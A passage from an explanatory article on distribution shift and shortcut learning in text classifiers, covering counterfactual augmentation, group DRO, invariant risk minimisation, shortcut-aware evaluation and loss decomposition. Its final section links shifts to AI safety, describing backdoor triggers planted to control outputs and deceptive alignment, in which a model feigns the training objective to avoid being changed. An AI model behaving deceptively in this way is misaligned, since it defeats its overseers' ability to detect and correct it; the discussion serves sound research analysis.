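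These experiments used small models from 2019. With a larger RoBERTa, confidence performed almost as well as perplexity on IMDB and Yelp, perhaps because the larger model's representations include more of the background. Li and colleagues' broader criticism of confidence, described earlier, is more recent. Yang and colleagues mention CoNAL as an alternative when the training distribution is hidden, as with commercial models. CoNAL generates examples of new classes to simulate unseen labels.

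### Choosing a remedy

Yang and colleagues sort remedies into data augmentation, methods that act on a model's representations, and training methods. None of these groups is limited to one half of their taxonomy. The studio example makes the main methods easy to compare, because a good remedy should lead training to produce Model A, which uses the sentiment word, rather than Model B.

#### Altered copies of the training data

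Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples. Semi-factual copies keep the original label, while counterfactual copies change it. To make a semi-factual copy of a positive review, an editor might swap the studio's name and keep the verdict. To make a counterfactual copy, the editor might keep the studio's name, replace "delightful" with "tedious" and relabel the review as negative.

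Suppose every review gets one copy of either kind. The name matches the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, or 50% overall, while the sentiment word still matches it 90% of the time. On the enlarged training set, Model A scores 90% and Model B scores 50%, so ordinary training is now more likely to produce Model A.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people revise the premise or the hypothesis of textual inference examples from SNLI so that the label changed.

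| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on revised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

At equal size, the mixed training set raised accuracy on revised pairs by 11.7 points and lowered it on original pairs by 4.3. Training on 60 times as much ordinary data still gave lower accuracy on the revised pairs. The revisions also made the label much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. Including them in the training data lowered a hypothesis-only model's accuracy on SNLI's test set from 69% to 44%. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed training set, because its revised pairs came from the same editing process as the revised test pairs.

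*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that small edits produce simplistic changes, and uses a language model to make looser counterfactuals with larger edits and more varied wording. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification in the original domain and in new ones, and in some settings worked better than adding counterfactuals written by people. A technique for breaking shortcuts therefore also helped with a change of domain.

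#### Worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min_f max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where f is the model and the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. In the studio example, the natural groups are reviews in which the name agrees with the label and reviews in which it misleads.

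| | Name agrees (95% of reviews) | Name misleads (5%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

B scores better on the ordinary training objective, but A scores much better on the worst-group objective. A less extreme change also reverses the order, because A scores better once the misleading reviews carry more than 10% of the total weight.

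Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method without this requirement, called Just Train Twice. Developers train a simple model, find the examples it gets wrong and give those examples more weight when they train a second model. If the simple model is B, its errors are exactly the reviews with a misleading name. Multiplying the weight of those reviews by more than 19/9 (about 2.1) makes A more accurate than B on the weighted data.

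Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that worst-group training, or group DRO, can fail in large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any group for the method to correct, and still do badly on new examples from a small group. Stronger regularisation, through either a heavier penalty on large weights or early stopping, solved this problem. Combined with group DRO, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one textual inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

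#### Invariance

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, requires training data from several environments, such as reviews from different years. It looks for a representation Φ of the input and a single classifier w on top of it that is the best possible one in every environment:

min Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) for every e

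R_e is the expected loss in environment e, the minimum is over Φ and w, and w′ is any classifier that could replace w. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting combination of Φ and w an invariant predictor.

Suppose the studio's name agrees with the label 98% of the time in one year of training data and 92% in another, while the sentiment word agrees 90% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only the name should be 98% confident in the first year and 92% in the second, so no single version of it is best in both. The constraint therefore rules out the name, alone or combined with the word, but allows the word alone, because 90% is the right confidence in both years.

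This works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. With the 0-or-1 loss, "follow the name" is the best rule in both years, so the shortcut passes. It also passes if the name agrees 95% of the time in both years. Real guarantees also depend on conditions. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee for IRM covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

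#### The same methods on both sides

In their preprint, Yang and colleagues remark that methods for different OOD problems "share a large degree of similarities", which they attribute to a common root. They use this to argue for testing all models under the same conditions. One of their examples is the use of counterfactuals against both spurious features and annotation artefacts. This example is weak support, since an artefact is itself a spurious feature. The main text of the published version does not include the remark.

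Group DRO can help with both data-distribution and feature-distribution problems. If the groups are film and book reviews, and a classifier scores 95% on the first and 75% on the second, the method gives more weight to book reviews. That is the right response to a data-distribution problem in which book reviews become more common. Liu and colleagues explain that the method can also help with spurious correlations because a change in one is usually also a change in the proportions of groups. Suppose one studio's films received mostly good reviews in training and another's mostly bad ones. If this pattern later reverses, every combination of studio and verdict has already occurred in training, and only the proportions are new.

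None of these methods would help Model A with sentiment words that never occurred in training, unless an editor happened to add them. The choice of remedy therefore depends more on whether the training data contain the relevant examples, and whether developers can identify them, than on whether the problem lies in data or features. *OoD-Bench* found that different methods did best on different shifts, but hardly any beat ordinary training on realistic shortcuts, so its results do not overturn this conclusion.

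### Reading an evaluation

Researchers often treat a good score on an outside dataset as a sign that a model does not rely on shortcuts. The question-answering study by Štefánik and colleagues tests this inference on ten models, ranging from BERT-base to large versions of ELECTRA, T5 and DeBERTa. Five of the ten were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face.

A model that uses one of the five shortcuts in the study prefers an answer that

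- is close to words from the question;
- is the first entity of the right type, such as the first person named after a "who" question;
- matches rare keywords in the question;
- shares any words with the question;
- has a typical length.

The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each dataset matches their ranking by reliance on shortcuts, first on average and then for answer length alone.

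| Test set | All five shortcuts | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD, held-back questions | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | −0.47 |

The measure is Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. Ten models make 45 pairs. A value of 0.81 means that the rankings agree on about nine pairs in ten, and 0.09 means that they agree on just over half. The gap between TriviaQA and ordinary SQuAD questions amounts to two or three pairs, so it is weak evidence that TriviaQA is the better test. Another table in the paper gives TriviaQA 0.87. The failure of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions is much clearer.

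Averaging many datasets does not solve the problem. The average score matched reliance on shortcuts at 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone, and that average includes the in-distribution SQuAD score. The tests are also worst at revealing the most damaging shortcut, answer length. It lowered every model's accuracy more than any other shortcut did, but no dataset's ranking matched it above 0.29.

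Choosing by the wrong score leads to a less suitable model, though in this study the difference was small. T5-large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy where a shortcut did not apply. ELECTRA-large, which relied least on shortcuts and tied for first place on SQuAD, lost 3.61%.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were the least informative datasets because of their format. SearchQA separates parts of its passages with special markers, and NaturalQuestions has references within the text. A model's score on these datasets may mostly reflect how well it handles the format, which is a data-distribution problem. The division between data and features is useful here because it gives a reason to measure reliance on shortcuts separately. However, the study covers only known shortcuts in one task, and its models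 are far behind current ones.

### Explaining a fall in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide a model's loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in p(y|x). Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x under the training distribution P, and R_Q(x) the same under the test distribution Q. These can only be compared for inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that favours inputs common to P and Q:

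s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | More of the familiar inputs that were already difficult |
| E_S[R_Q − R_P] | A change in p(y\|x) for familiar inputs |
| E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Inputs that were rare or absent in training |

In the film and book example, where x is the genre, S gives each genre a probability of one half. The classifier's error is 7% in training, 15% under S and 23% in the test. The two input terms are 8 points each, and the middle term is 0 because the error rate within each genre does not change.

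Their main real example is a model that predicts from census data whether people have a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The three terms came to 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 points. Most of the loss came from the second, the change in p(y|x), as expected with education left out. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

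The terms can also suggest likely remedies, such as collecting more data, but they don't determine which one to use. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17.2 points on the general population through unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing through the other two terms. Adding older people to the training data raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another test, the training data included older people but over-represented young ones. Unfamiliar inputs still accounted for most of the loss, 5.15 points of about 7.5, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

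As with the distinction between covariate and concept shift, the result depends on what counts as the input. Model B's loss of 85 points is entirely a change in p(y|x) if x is only the studio's name, but it moves to the input terms if x is the full review. (With long texts, the calculation would also fail in practice, because almost no review occurs in both distributions.)

Cai and colleagues found the same effect with learned features. They trained two classifiers on satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other, called DANN, learned features that make training and test images hard to tell apart. The table uses each classifier's own features to divide up its loss of accuracy.

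| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult features | 2.82 points | 0.25 points |
| Change in p(y\|features) | −0.04 points | 5.29 points |
| Unfamiliar features | 4.62 points | 1.49 points |

The images were the same, and the total loss was similar, at 7.4 and 7.0 points. But the loss appears to come from new inputs in the first column and from a changed relationship with the label in the second. DANN made the test images look familiar to the network, but the same features then went with different labels. For a trained network, the division between these two causes therefore depends partly on the model.

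A large middle term also leaves open which relationship has changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, address this for data in tables. They keep the original model and add a correction that uses as few features as possible:

g(E_Q[y|x]) = h(x) + φ(x)ᵀδ

Here h is the original model's prediction, g converts the average label to the same scale, φ(x) is a list of features and δ contains their corrections. A penalty pushes most of these corrections to zero. If h were the log odds given by the best predictor for the original studio data, the sentiment word would need no correction. The name would need a correction of −log 171, to cancel its old odds of 19 to 1 and replace them with 9 to 1 in the other direction. In medical records, the method detected a weaker association between respiratory failure and COVID-19 hospitalisation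 after the Omicron variant appeared. Applying it to text would require a list of meaningful features, which researchers often lack.

### Shifts and safety problems

Liu and colleagues also distinguish six causes of distribution shift and match them with AI safety problems that have similar mathematical definitions, so that methods might transfer.

| Cause of shift | What changes | Related safety problem |
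|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias | p(x), but not p(y\|x) | Choosing a small training set that works as well as a large one |
| Group selection bias | The proportions of known groups | Unequal error rates between groups |
| Environmental change | One feature's link with the label, while another's stays stable | Unfair predictions, uninterpretable features, failures of inner alignment, backdoor attacks |
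| Content change | Correlations between features | Uninterpretable features |
| Generalised label shift | Label frequencies, while some features stay stable within each label | Predictions that treat groups differently when the correct label is the same |
| Open-set label shift | A new label appears | Measuring a model's uncertainty |

Some of these links are close. The trigger in a backdoor attack, such as a rare word, is a shortcut that an attacker plants in training examples with a chosen label and later uses to control the model's output. Other links are loose. The first row counts as safety only because cheaper training would let more researchers examine advanced models.

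Inner alignment is the match between the objective developers train a system on and the objective the system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective and the mesa-objective. Liu and colleagues argue that a shortcut can make the two differ. In the studio example, the base objective would be to predict the verdict, and the mesa-objective would be to follow the studio's name. Both lead to the same prediction on 95% of training reviews, but to different predictions when the studios' fortunes change. Liu and colleagues conclude that any method that counters such shortcuts can improve inner alignment.

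This is plausible when the misleading cue is visible and can be varied during training. In one of their examples, a driving agent trained where traffic jams occur only in the daytime may learn to associate jams with daylight. Including some jams at night would break the association, much as counterfactual reviews break the link with the studio. But the comparison uses the word "objective" loosely, because Hubinger and colleagues were describing a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, while Model B only applies a fixed rule.

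The argument is much weaker for deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective and pretends to share it to avoid being changed by training. Liu and colleagues grant that deceptive alignment does not fit their definition of environmental change perfectly, but still expect methods for such shifts to hold promise. Those methods depend on differences within the training data. Group DRO needs a group on which the model does badly, and IRM needs a shortcut that works better in some environments than in others. A deceptive model that behaves well throughout training provides neither, because its loss is as low as an honest model's in every group and every environment.

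A deceptively aligned model would change its behaviour in response to a sign that training is over, and that sign may never have appeared in training. This makes it more like the new sentiment words than the reversed studio names, and reweighting cannot help with an input that has no examples. Developers could try to imitate real use during training, but this would work only if the model responded to the imitation as it would to real use. Liu and colleagues describe research on deceptive alignment as still mostly limited to high-level discussion and attempts to identify it.
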